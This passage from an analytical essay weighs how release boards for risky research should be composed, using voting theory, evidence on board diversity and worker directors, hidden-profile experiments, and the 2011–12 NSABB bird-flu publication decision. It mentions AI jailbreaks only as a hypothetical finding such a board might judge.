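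But a mixed board usually adds other members to the specialists instead of replacing them. If four members who are each right 60% of the time join the five specialists, the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If the four are each right 70% of the time, it rises to 93%. Less accurate members can therefore improve the board, because their votes sometimes overturn a mistake made by most of the specialists.

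In practice nobody knows these percentages. Release decisions are so hard to score that no candidate for a board has a reliable record of making them, and qualifications may be a poor substitute. Someone who can show that a jailbreak works on eight models may have little idea whether fraudsters would bother to use it. The value of ability also varied by task in the earlier research summarised by *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study. Diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated quantities, ability mattered more in hard technical problems, and for decisions it was often unclear which mattered more. A release decision involves all three kinds of task.

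For estimates there is an exact formula. If *n* members give estimates *s*ᵢ of a true value θ, and *c* is their average, then

(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. Suppose the nine judges estimate how many weeks outsiders will take to find the jailbreak, and the true answer is 10. Three say 4 weeks, three say 10 and three say 19. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1, which equals the average individual squared error of 39 minus the spread of 38.

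Because the spread can't be negative, by this measure the group's average estimate is never worse than its average member. It can be worse than the best members, as it is here, because three judges were exactly right. Adding people who disagree doesn't necessarily make a board more accurate. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that one can't increase the spread while holding individual error fixed, since both depend on the same estimates. If the three judges who said 19 weeks had said 31, the spread would have risen from 38 to 134, but the average individual error would have risen to 159 and the group's squared error from 1 to 25. Disagreement helps when mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but it can also come from a member who is wildly wrong.

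### Can variety matter more than ability?

Some supporters of mixed groups go further and claim that variety matters more than ability. They cite a computer simulation that Hong and Page (2004) described in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, where a randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individual performers.

The solvers were simple search procedures. In effect, each tried to find the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, with heights set at random. A solver had three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 13. It checked the point that far ahead for each length in turn, moved there if it was higher, and stopped when none of its steps led upwards. There were 6,840 possible solvers. Hong and Page compared ten chosen at random with the ten that did best alone. They explained the result by saying that the best performers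 tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places, while a member of a random team can often carry on from where another stopped. They also published a theorem that they presented as the logic behind the simulation.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample relies on two points having the same height. Without such ties, the theorem holds, but mainly because of how it sets up the contest. Its assumptions mean that every solver sometimes gets stuck and that some other solver can always carry on. Both teams draw from unlimited copies of each solver. With six kinds of solver, a random team of 50 almost certainly includes all six and so finds the top. The rival team, made up of the best 50 of 10,000 random draws, is almost certainly 50 copies of the single best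 solver, so it gets stuck wherever one copy would. As Thompson says, this has no bearing on hiring, since an employer can't recruit 50 copies of an applicant.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. When she built teams to be as varied as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search procedures. Her test is good evidence against choosing board members to be as different as possible, but weaker evidence against the more modest idea that ten top performers may all get stuck in the same place.

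Romaniega adds that the theorem assumes no solver makes an answer worse and every team ends in complete agreement. After changing these assumptions, Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which an able, fairly uniform team beats a varied team that has one member who makes one kind of mistake. That result depends just as heavily on its assumptions, so it is no better a guide to real boards. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated Hong and Page's models, reaches the most sensible conclusion, which is that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models can't reliably show when.

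The theorem is especially hard to apply to release decisions because it assumes that all the solvers measure height in the same way. When one finds a higher point, the others accept it as an improvement. Members of a release board often can't tell which of two decisions would turn out better, and they may not agree on what "better" means.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

A simple rule for a board is to release a finding if its benefit exceeds the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Suppose publishing the jailbreak would bring 10 units of benefit and misuse would do 100 units of harm. The board should then release it if the probability of misuse is below 10%. If one member puts that probability at 5% and another at 20%, they disagree about a fact, and evidence might settle it, such as what attackers did with earlier jailbreaks. If both accept 5% but one counts the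 harm as 400 units because the victims would be children, that member votes to withhold, and more evidence about attackers will not change the vote.

Condorcet's theorem covers only questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The probability of misuse has such an answer, so nine independent judgements can correct one another. People disagree about whether there is a correct way to weigh a child's suffering against faster repairs to AI models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a society could agree on such a standard beforehand, and board members could then be right or wrong about how to apply it. Without an agreed standard, a majority shows only which values most members hold, and whoever allocates the seats has largely decided the result. If five members' groups would each gain 1 unit from a release and the other four would each lose 10, a board whose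 members vote for their own groups approves it 5–4, at a net loss of 35 units.

Affected groups have a claim to seats even if they know less about AI. Bostrom and colleagues similarly point out that a vote among only those able to take a risky action could ignore millions of people who would suffer the consequences. It would also leave out anyone who decided years ago that the work was too dangerous and so never learned to do it. But specialists are better placed to estimate how likely misuse is.

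A board also has to choose whether to vote on the whole decision or on its parts. Suppose the nine judges agree that they should release the jailbreak only if publication would help developers and misuse is unlikely. Three accept both claims, three think publication would help but misuse is likely, and three think misuse is unlikely but publication wouldn't help. If the board votes on release, it decides 6–3 to withhold. If it votes on the two claims separately, it accepts each by 6–3 and so must release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more reliable method depends roughly on whether members are better at judging the parts or the whole. Separate votes would probably suit a mixed board if each member knew enough to judge every part. If only the engineers understand the repairs and only the police understand the criminals, separate majority votes would let members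 who don't understand a claim outvote those who do, on both claims.

### Why honest judges might not vote honestly

The calculations so far assume that members vote for what they believe. Under a unanimity rule they may have reason not to, even if they share the same values. Suppose one of the nine judges thinks the jailbreak is harmful. Her vote changes the result only if the other eight all vote for release. If they judge independently and vote honestly, and half of all findings are harmful, then the chance that she is right and the other eight are wrong is about one in 16,000. She should therefore vote for release. If every judge reasons this way, the board approves everything, whatever its members believe.

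That extreme outcome is unstable, because once the others stop voting honestly, their votes give her no reason to doubt her own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Convicting the Innocent* that when jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can make both kinds of error common, and a larger jury may even convict more innocent defendants. In a model of this kind, if nine judges must all agree to release a finding and regard the two errors as equally bad, a judge who thinks a finding harmful still votes to release it about three-quarters of the time. The board then releases 13% of harmful findings and withholds 37% of harmless ones. Under simple majority, it misjudges 2% of each. These judges also have no reason to vote dishonestly under that rule, because a vote is decisive only when the others split 4–4, and an even split gives a judge no new evidence about the finding.

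Few people probably reason this way. Some never think of it, and others care about voting honestly for its own sake. The desire to vote honestly should be strongest in a large electorate, where one vote almost never matters, and weaker on a board of nine. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can be rational if jurors talk before they vote, or if a hung jury leads to a mistrial. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A release board would lose the benefit of mistrials if its rules treated disagreement as a decision to withhold. Its members could still talk first, but those who weigh harms differently would have a reason to exaggerate or hide what they know, because any one of them could get a finding withheld. Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some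 people have thought".

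## Do more diverse boards make better decisions?

Nobody appears to have compared the release decisions of diverse and uniform boards. The nearest evidence comes from company boards, whose membership and results are public, and from laboratory experiments on small groups, in which the researchers know the right answer. Company boards, like release boards, have to decide as a group with incomplete information. But researchers usually judge company boards by profits or share prices, and a company can profit from a decision that harms people outside it.

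### Women directors and company performance

Researchers have studied gender diversity more than any other kind of board diversity. Post and Byron's 2015 meta-analysis covered 140 studies of about 90,070 firms in 35 countries, according to Lehigh University's *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*. *Does Gender Matter?*, another meta-analysis (Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2015), reports that Post and Byron found a correlation of 0.047 between women's representation and accounting returns, such as profit relative to assets, and a correlation of 0.014 with market performance. Even the larger figure means that women's representation accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in returns (0.047²). Carrier Management (2014) adds that the relationship with financial performance was positive in countries with high gender equality and negative in less equal ones.

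Pletzer and colleagues used stricter criteria, accepting only peer-reviewed studies that measured the percentage of women on the board. They found 20, covering 3,097 firms, and a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.07. The two meta-analyses agree, but 13 of the 20 studies are in both, so they aren't independent. The boards in the smaller meta-analysis had about eight members on average, of whom 14% were women, so these studies mostly show what happens when a board has one woman instead of none or two. Pletzer and colleagues point out that other directors may treat a lone woman as a token and not take her seriously. A single lay member on a board of AI engineers could have the same problem.

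Profits also depend on much besides the board. Pletzer and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed only 5–6% of the variation in company performance to the chief executive and the finance chief. Suppose the quality of a board's decisions explains 5% of the variation in profits, a correlation of about 0.22. If diversity had a correlation of 0.2 with the quality of decisions, and affected profits in no other way, its correlation with profits would be 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.045, which is almost exactly what Post and Byron found. Their result is therefore compatible with a modest improvement in decisions. It is equally compatible with no improvement, because profitable companies may appoint more women. Adding more firms to the sample would not show which explanation is right.

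Byron told Academy of Management Today that adding women had a positive effect on how closely boards monitored managers and how much they took part in strategy. *Women on Boards of Directors and Corporate Social Performance* (Byron and Post, 2016) pooled 87 samples and found that having more women on a board was generally linked to more socially responsible practices and a better social reputation. A release board has to scrutinise a research team's claims and consider people outside the organisation, so these results are more encouraging than the ones about profit. But they don't establish cause, since a company that worries about its reputation may appoint women and adopt responsible practices for the same reason.

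### Norway's quota

Studying companies that had no choice about diversifying their boards can help separate cause from effect. Norway required its public limited companies to have gender-balanced boards, with women holding about 40% of seats, and all of them had complied by April 2008. Ahern and Dittmar (2012) used the law as a natural experiment, studying 248 listed firms from 2001 to 2009, and concluded that it was costly. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, *The Changing of the Boards*, shares in firms with no women directors fell 3.5% relative to their industry when news of the quota broke, while shares in other Norwegian firms hardly moved. A forced 10% increase in women's representation lowered Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, by 0.19 from an average of 1.53. Ahern and Dittmar blamed inexperience, since 31% of the new women directors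 had been chief executives, compared with 69% of the men who stayed.

*Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) reanalyses the evidence, and its objections are convincing. Ahern and Dittmar measured share prices over the five trading days around a newspaper interview on Friday 22 February 2002, in which the industry minister unexpectedly supported a quota. But the minister withdrew his support the next day. Eckbo and colleagues found no significant fall on the Friday and a fall of about 2% on the Monday, when investors had just learned that a quota was less likely. Taken at face value, Monday's fall would mean that investors wanted the quota.

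It probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because share prices in the same market tend to move together. If the correlation between any two firms' daily returns is ρ, a researcher who ignores it will underestimate the standard error of the average return of *N* firms by a factor of

√(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ahern and Dittmar had 94 firms in this part of their study, and a typical correlation between firms on the Oslo exchange is 0.1, so the factor is 3.2. With that correlation, the 94 firms provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Once Eckbo and colleagues corrected for the correlation, none of the five days showed a significant change. They still estimated a fall of 2.2% for the whole period, but chance could easily account for it.

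The long-run fall in Tobin's Q has a different weakness. Firms with more women directors in 2002 tended to be larger, and the supposed effect of the quota appeared only during the financial crisis. Eckbo and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the share of women with firm size. When they removed five large government-controlled firms, which had better access to capital during the crisis, the effect on value was no longer statistically significant.

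Norway's quota therefore offers no good evidence that changing a board's membership by law made it better or worse. Eckbo and colleagues think the country had enough qualified women to fill the seats. *Board gender-balancing and insider trading performance* (Eckbo and Ødegaard, 2025) supports this with evidence on how the stock market reacted when directors bought their own company's shares. Investors usually take such a purchase as a sign that the director knows something good about the company. Before the quota, the average market reaction to women's purchases was zero, and afterwards it was similar to the reaction to men's. Investors evidently came to believe that the women were as well informed as the men. A release board may have more trouble finding qualified people, since few consumer advocates or police officers have studied how AI models fail.

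### Variety and risk-taking

In *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018) scored the boards of US companies in the S&P 1,500 from 1996 to 2014 on how much their members varied in gender, age, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and experience on other boards. They wanted to know whether disagreement makes a board erratic or keeps it from doing anything extreme. Companies with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices, borrowed less, paid higher dividends and changed their policies less from year to year. Yet they spent more on research and development and obtained more patents for each dollar spent.

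Cautious companies might prefer diverse boards, so Bernile and colleagues used air routes to isolate the board's effect. Directors are easier to recruit if they can fly to headquarters without changing planes. A company with direct flights to places with a diverse pool of potential directors therefore tends to have a more diverse board, for reasons that should have little to do with how risky the company is. Using this method in their 2016 working paper, Bernile and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in board diversity lowers the annual volatility of share returns by 24 percentage points, which is itself about one standard deviation. That seems too large an effect for a change in who attends board meetings. Airlines may also add routes to cities whose businesses are changing in other ways, which would undermine the method.

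Other researchers have reached different conclusions about risk. Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, whose work the CFA Institute (2016) summarises, found that riskier firms are less likely to have women directors, but that appointing women doesn't change a firm's risk. Bernile and colleagues cite one study linking ethnic diversity to more volatile performance and another linking gender diversity to greater risk-taking by banks. They suggest that differences in samples and methods may explain the conflicting results. Their sample leaves out financial institutions, and they found that no single kind of diversity accounted for their result.

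If the finding about stable policies is right, a diverse release board might be more consistent than a uniform one, but it might also be slower. The effect on risk was weaker when markets were volatile, and Bernile and colleagues think this is because a uniform board can react faster. They inferred this from share prices rather than by timing decisions, but slowness is a reasonable worry for a board that has to act while a jailbreak is already spreading.

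### What profit leaves out

Suppose a company has built a tool that generates jailbreaks, and its board has to decide whether to sell it to security testers. Sales would bring in $1 million, but criminals would use the tool to steal $10 million from other companies' customers. If the board approves the sale and nobody sues, the company's accounts improve. If the board refuses, the company forgoes the $1 million, and the thefts it prevented don't appear in its accounts. A researcher who judged the board by profit would therefore rate refusal as the worse decision, although it is the better one. Judging by share price would give the same wrong result, except where investors expect the company to pay for the damage.

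Annual profit also combines thousands of decisions, most of them made by staff, whereas a release board might make a few dozen, in which one bad mistake outweighs everything else. A board could improve average profits slightly and still be no better at avoiding that mistake. The correlations between diversity and profit, whether positive or negative, are therefore very weak evidence about release decisions. Studies of how boards monitor managers, change policy or exchange information are more useful, because a release board has to do those things too.

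### Seats for workers

Worker directors represent a group with its own interests, whereas women directors are not delegates for women. Boards with worker directors are therefore the closest corporate parallel to a board with seats for different sectors. Critics of giving workers board seats, a practice known as codetermination, have long feared that workers would use them to raise wages at the expense of investment. In 1979 the economists Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers would start "eating it up", meaning the firm and its assets.

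A 1994 German reform provided a good test. Until then, stock corporations generally had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and takes part in major decisions. The reform kept this rule for older corporations but abolished it for those founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after it. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

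Worker directors made little difference to wages. Jäger and colleagues estimated that they raised a firm's pay, relative to what similar workers earn elsewhere, by between 0.4% and 2.3%. None of these estimates was clearly different from zero, and the data rule out an effect above 4%. Investment did not fall, contrary to Jensen and Meckling's prediction. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, firms with worker directors had 40–50% more long-term capital, which seems a large effect for a few directors to have.

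Supervisory boards reportedly make most decisions unanimously, according to Jäger and colleagues. This could mean that worker directors and shareholder directors persuade each other, or that worker directors don't oppose what they can't stop. With three of nine seats, worker directors win a contested vote only if at least two of the six shareholder directors join them. A 1951 law gave workers in the German coal and steel industries half the seats, with no tie-breaking vote for shareholders. A 1981 study by Svejnar, which Jäger and colleagues cite, found that this raised wages by 6%. The study relied on industry averages, so it is weaker evidence than the 1994 comparison, but it suggests that delegates may pursue their group's interests more effectively when others can't outvote them.

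From 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, but with very little power. Each firm could negotiate the form, and most chose an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on the board or another management body. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the law. The 2024 version put the increase in labour productivity at about 7%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. Profit margins did not change. Workers were also about 14% less likely to leave involuntarily for unemployment or other non-employment, though Finland was in a deep recession at the time and the effect might be smaller in normal years.

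Harju and colleagues think productivity rose because workers told managers things they didn't know. The worker representatives they interviewed described their role as improving communication and cooperation, and did not believe they had direct power over decisions. This suggests that members of an advisory release board can improve decisions without a binding vote. Profit was again a misleading measure, since someone who looked only at profit margins would have concluded that the law had no effect.

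Directors may have little influence if they are left out of the committees where boards prepare many of their decisions. France made worker directors compulsory in large companies in 2013. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that these directors had limited access to such committees, and found no significant effect on company performance. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examined the 2015 extension of the rule to companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), the French results resemble those from Germany and Finland, even though French employers and unions are much more hostile to each other.

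That similarity makes it less likely that worker directors are harmless only in countries with friendly industrial relations. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer also compared countries before and after ten major reforms between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on growth in wages, productivity or GDP per person, although the estimates were imprecise. Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers and partly because many European firms consulted their workers anyway.

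These studies are some evidence that a board can include an interest group's delegates and still function. But worker directors have a strong reason to cooperate, since they lose their jobs if the company fails. A consumer group's delegate loses nothing if an AI developer misses a deadline, and a rival developer's delegate might welcome the delay. A release board might also have no majority group, and could then stall on decisions that a German supervisory board would settle by a vote. The French government's strategy commission concluded in *Worker participation and social democracy in France* (2026) that economic efficiency alone cannot justify more worker directors, and that the case must also rest on social democracy. The equivalent argument for a representative release board is its legitimacy.

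### When members know different things

Finnish managers benefited from facts that only their workers knew. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each group member has some information the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what they know.

Suppose the file on a jailbreak gives all nine members of a release board the same three reasons to publish it. Four members also each know one reason to withhold it that nobody else on the board knows. For example, a police officer has heard that fraudsters are looking for such a prompt, and an engineer knows that one developer will need months to repair its model. If all the reasons are equally strong, every member arrives at the meeting in favour of release, because nobody knows more than one reason against it. Yet the members together know four reasons to withhold the jailbreak and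 only three to publish it.

Discussion may not reveal this, even if nobody hides anything or argues in bad faith. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all nine know will come up 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), but a fact that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. The board will hear all four reasons to withhold less than 1% of the time. Even if each member were 90% likely to mention a fact she knows, the board would hear all four only about two-thirds of the time.

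In the classic 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was better than the others. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only part of it, fewer than a quarter did, although the four together still had everything they needed.

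Many later experiments had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which applies the method to directors, the review showed that groups often fail to share what only one member knows and tend to stay with the option most members preferred beforehand. This is a serious problem for a mixed board, whose main advantage in accuracy is supposed to come from its members knowing different things.

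A board can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The conflict could be worse on a board of delegates, because members may suspect that the devil's advocate is really arguing for an employer. Other experiments suggest that a devil's advocate helps less when the crucial facts are harder to bring out.

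The hidden-profile results apply to release boards more directly than findings about profits do, because the experimenters could check whether each group had chosen correctly. Unlike the students in those experiments, members of a real board may have weeks to read the file, and they usually know who the police officer is and can ask her about fraud. But they may also have reasons to keep quiet that the students lacked. A developer's delegate might not want competitors to learn how long a repair will take, and a government official might not be free to discuss classified evidence.

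### Expertise or demographic variety?

In these experiments, the researchers create diversity by giving members different facts, and the members' age, sex or ethnicity plays no part. Studies of working teams do not clearly show that diversity of expertise helps groups more than demographic diversity does, though one might expect this from the experiments. A meta-analysis of 45 results by Webber and Donahue, cited by Pletzer and colleagues, found no significant relationship between performance and either differences closely related to the job, such as education, or less closely related ones, such as age and gender. Researchers have since pooled hundreds of studies, and the average correlation between performance and each kind of diversity is positive but below 0.1. Bernile and colleagues likewise found that neither the demographic half of their index nor the half about education and experience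 explained their results alone.

These averages include many teams whose work doesn't depend on combining different knowledge. A team processing insurance claims may gain nothing from having a chemist, while a board judging a paper on AI and toxins may badly need one. The studies also use crude measures of expertise. Whether two directors have different degrees may not show whether they know different things about a decision. For a release board, it would be more useful to ask which facts a decision depends on and whether any member is likely to know them.

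If diversity is measured by relevant knowledge, nine AI engineers from nine countries could be less diverse than an engineer, a fraud investigator and a child-protection worker from the same town. But demographic differences sometimes come with relevant knowledge. If a jailbreak works mainly in Swahili, a Swahili speaker who lives among the people fraudsters would target may know things about the likely harm that none of the board's engineers know.

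## What happened when mixed boards ruled on risky research?

Boards have judged risky research in biology and medicine for decades. The closest precedent for a board on AI safety research is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended publishing two bird flu papers without their key details, but it reversed that recommendation in March 2012.

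### Who sits on the biosecurity board?

The US health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board's 2024 charter, reproduced on the NIH page of the same name, calls for expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security. It lists other expertise as optional, including law enforcement, scientific publishing, an "industry perspective" and a "public perspective". At least eight federal departments and offices send non-voting representatives.

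The board is less representative than this suggests. Voting members serve as individual experts and don't represent anyone else, and the charter doesn't reserve a seat for industry or the public. One member in 2012 was a retired judge, but the board was, and still is, closer to a panel of experts from many fields than to a board of delegates.

The board's decisions are advisory. They go to the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, and either may reject them. NIH also runs the board. Under the charter, an NIH employee calls the meetings, approves the agendas and can adjourn meetings. The charter provides staff support equal to a fifth of one full-time job, so members presumably rely heavily on the material NIH gives them. NIH had also helped pay for both bird flu studies.

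### The advice to redact

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. In October Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

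Each paper showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had known for certain and which health officials needed to know. Each also included details that would let others repeat the work. The board recommended publishing the finding without those details, and later stated that its members had been unanimous. According to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), the board had heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research. The government endorsed the advice and sent it to the researchers and the journals.

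Redaction would have reduced what Bostrom calls the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since every capable laboratory would still have learned that the experiment could work. Redaction also depended on giving the full details to the scientists and health officials who could use them, and no system for doing this existed. In March 2012 the board was still urging the government to build one and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, redaction meant withholding the details from nearly everyone, including people who tracked the virus in poultry.

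In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and public-health officials to discuss the papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka clarified important points, the group discussed unpublished data, and both then revised their manuscripts. The group preferred publishing the full papers after a delay over quickly publishing redacted versions. The US health department called the biosecurity board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March.

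### Twelve votes to six

This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12–6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), even the majority wanted Fouchier's paper revised before publication to clarify several scientific points, and they warned against adding anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

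The majority thought the revised paper would not let anyone do serious harm in the near term, because it did not describe a virus with both properties. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and choose which vaccines to stockpile, and new field data had strengthened this argument. They worried that other countries might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited the reversal to a better understanding of the public-health implications.

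The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted that viruses in nature would evolve as the laboratory virus had, and feared that officials watching for the laboratory mutations might miss more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

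Members on both sides wanted international cooperation, clearer policies and a system of controlled access. They disagreed mainly about what the virus could do and whether surveillance programs could use the results. Evidence could in principle have settled both questions, but settling the first would probably have required more experiments like those that had alarmed the board.

The size of the majority is little evidence that it was right. Suppose half of all such papers are harmful, and 18 members judge independently and are each wrong 20% of the time. In a 12–6 vote for release, six votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining six put the chance that the paper is harmful at about one in 4,000. Probably nobody left the March meeting that confident. The members had read the same manuscripts and listened to the same speakers for two days, so their judgements were far from independent,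 and a great deal depended on who had chosen the speakers.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, who directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota, was one of the dissenters on Fouchier's paper. In a six-page letter to NIH, leaked two weeks after the meeting, he wrote that NIH's choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing risks and benefits, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives the fullest account of the letter, but it was published by CIDRAP, Osterholm's own centre.

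Osterholm's specific complaints are more useful than the accusation. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their work. Nobody who worked on front-line surveillance of H5N1 spoke to the board, although much of the case for publication rested on surveillance. People who did that work had told Osterholm that the data would change little in the affected countries without major new resources. He also called the classified security briefing "useless" because it didn't cover careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories or extremists who might release a virus among pigs. The board saw no data on whether the mutations would help develop vaccines.

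Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected the charge. "There was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee," she wrote, in a letter quoted in CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She added that he had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

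Her first answer is about intentions and may well be true, but an agenda can favour one side without anyone intending it. The people who know most about how flu spreads are often the people who do this research, so an organiser who invites the leading experts will get a room full of people who have a stake in the result. Drug advisory committees have a similar problem. Patterson's point about the draft agenda is fair, although a member who sees an agenda in advance may not know which speakers have a stake.

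Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, also voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper and said the letter made "very valid points". The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, still accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April, and the two papers appeared in May and June.

### Did the board decide well?

More than a decade later, nobody can say with confidence whether the board was right to reverse itself. No known attack or outbreak has come from the two papers, but as with the mousepox study, that doesn't show publishing them was safe. The benefits are uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Its report, *High Risk Research* (2026), found no broad agreement on how far such work had led directly to vaccines or treatments. This gives the dissenters' scepticism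 some support, but it doesn't prove them right, because vaccines were only part of the majority's argument.

The quality of the reasoning is easier to judge. The board had a written framework for weighing risks and benefits before the papers arrived, and it published the minority's reasons beside the majority's, so anyone can see where the members disagreed. If Osterholm's account of the speakers is accurate, the evidence the members heard was not as good as their framework. Patterson's reported reply does not show that his account is wrong.

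The process took about six months from submission to the secretary's decision. That is bearable for a scientific paper, since ordinary review often takes months, but it would be far too slow for a jailbreak that other people are likely to discover within weeks. The board was struggling to keep up even in virology. Osterholm revealed that Fouchier had told the March meeting about a further result that wasn't in the manuscript, and Osterholm expected that result to come before the board next.

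The reversal is weak evidence of inconsistency because the board had revised papers, new field data and a security briefing the second time. The dissenters said they treated the two papers differently because Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains. A better test of consistency is to compare two groups that considered the original findings within about two months of each other. The American board wanted redaction, while the international group wanted full publication. The international group had more information but also included many more flu researchers, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the disagreement.

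Legitimacy suffered most. NIH had helped fund the research, ran the board, and chose the speakers, and its director received the advice. Even a fair meeting would have invited suspicion under those conditions, and because this one was closed, outsiders learned from a leaked letter how it had gone.

The board met once more in November 2012, then not again until October 2014. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that in July 2014 NIH emailed nearly half the members to say their service was ending. NIH called this routine rotation and said it had renewed the members' terms several times. There is no good evidence that NIH was punishing dissent, but an agency that can replace half its advisers can avoid advice it dislikes without having to overrule them.

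The board handled its next large task more openly. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which make pathogens more dangerous, and asked the board how to evaluate such proposals. By the time the board finished its report in May 2016, the process had included six public board meetings, two workshops at the National Academies, and a formal analysis of risks and benefits (NSABB, 2016). The 19 months this took is reasonable for writing a policy but far too long for deciding about a single paper.

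### The rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous pathogen research, and the next month NIH suspended funding for projects the order covered. On 20 July 2026 a new policy replaced the government's 2024 rules, which had widened the range of experiments that needed special review.

The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. A single new federal body must review any project that might fall into that category before an agency can fund it. ASPR, the part of the health department responsible for emergency preparedness, calls this an "independent third-party review body", though federal funding agencies set it up. Its members are officials and subject experts in fields from microbiology to ethics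 and law enforcement, and it has no seats for the public or patients.

In other respects the policy would have pleased Osterholm. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must give intelligence, defence and law-enforcement agencies a chance to share what they know. It should report to the public every year and reach its recommendations within 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases. It can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work did not qualify. It sends its recommendation to the funding agency, which makes the decision.

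The new body reviews proposals, so it decides much earlier in a project than the biosecurity board did in 2012. The policy leaves finished manuscripts largely to the journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review. This follows the biosecurity board's conclusion from the bird flu case that someone should catch such problems before the research is done rather than when a manuscript is ready. But the Australian scientists who made mousepox deadlier had not expected to, and a reviewer of their proposal might not have expected it either.

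The ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

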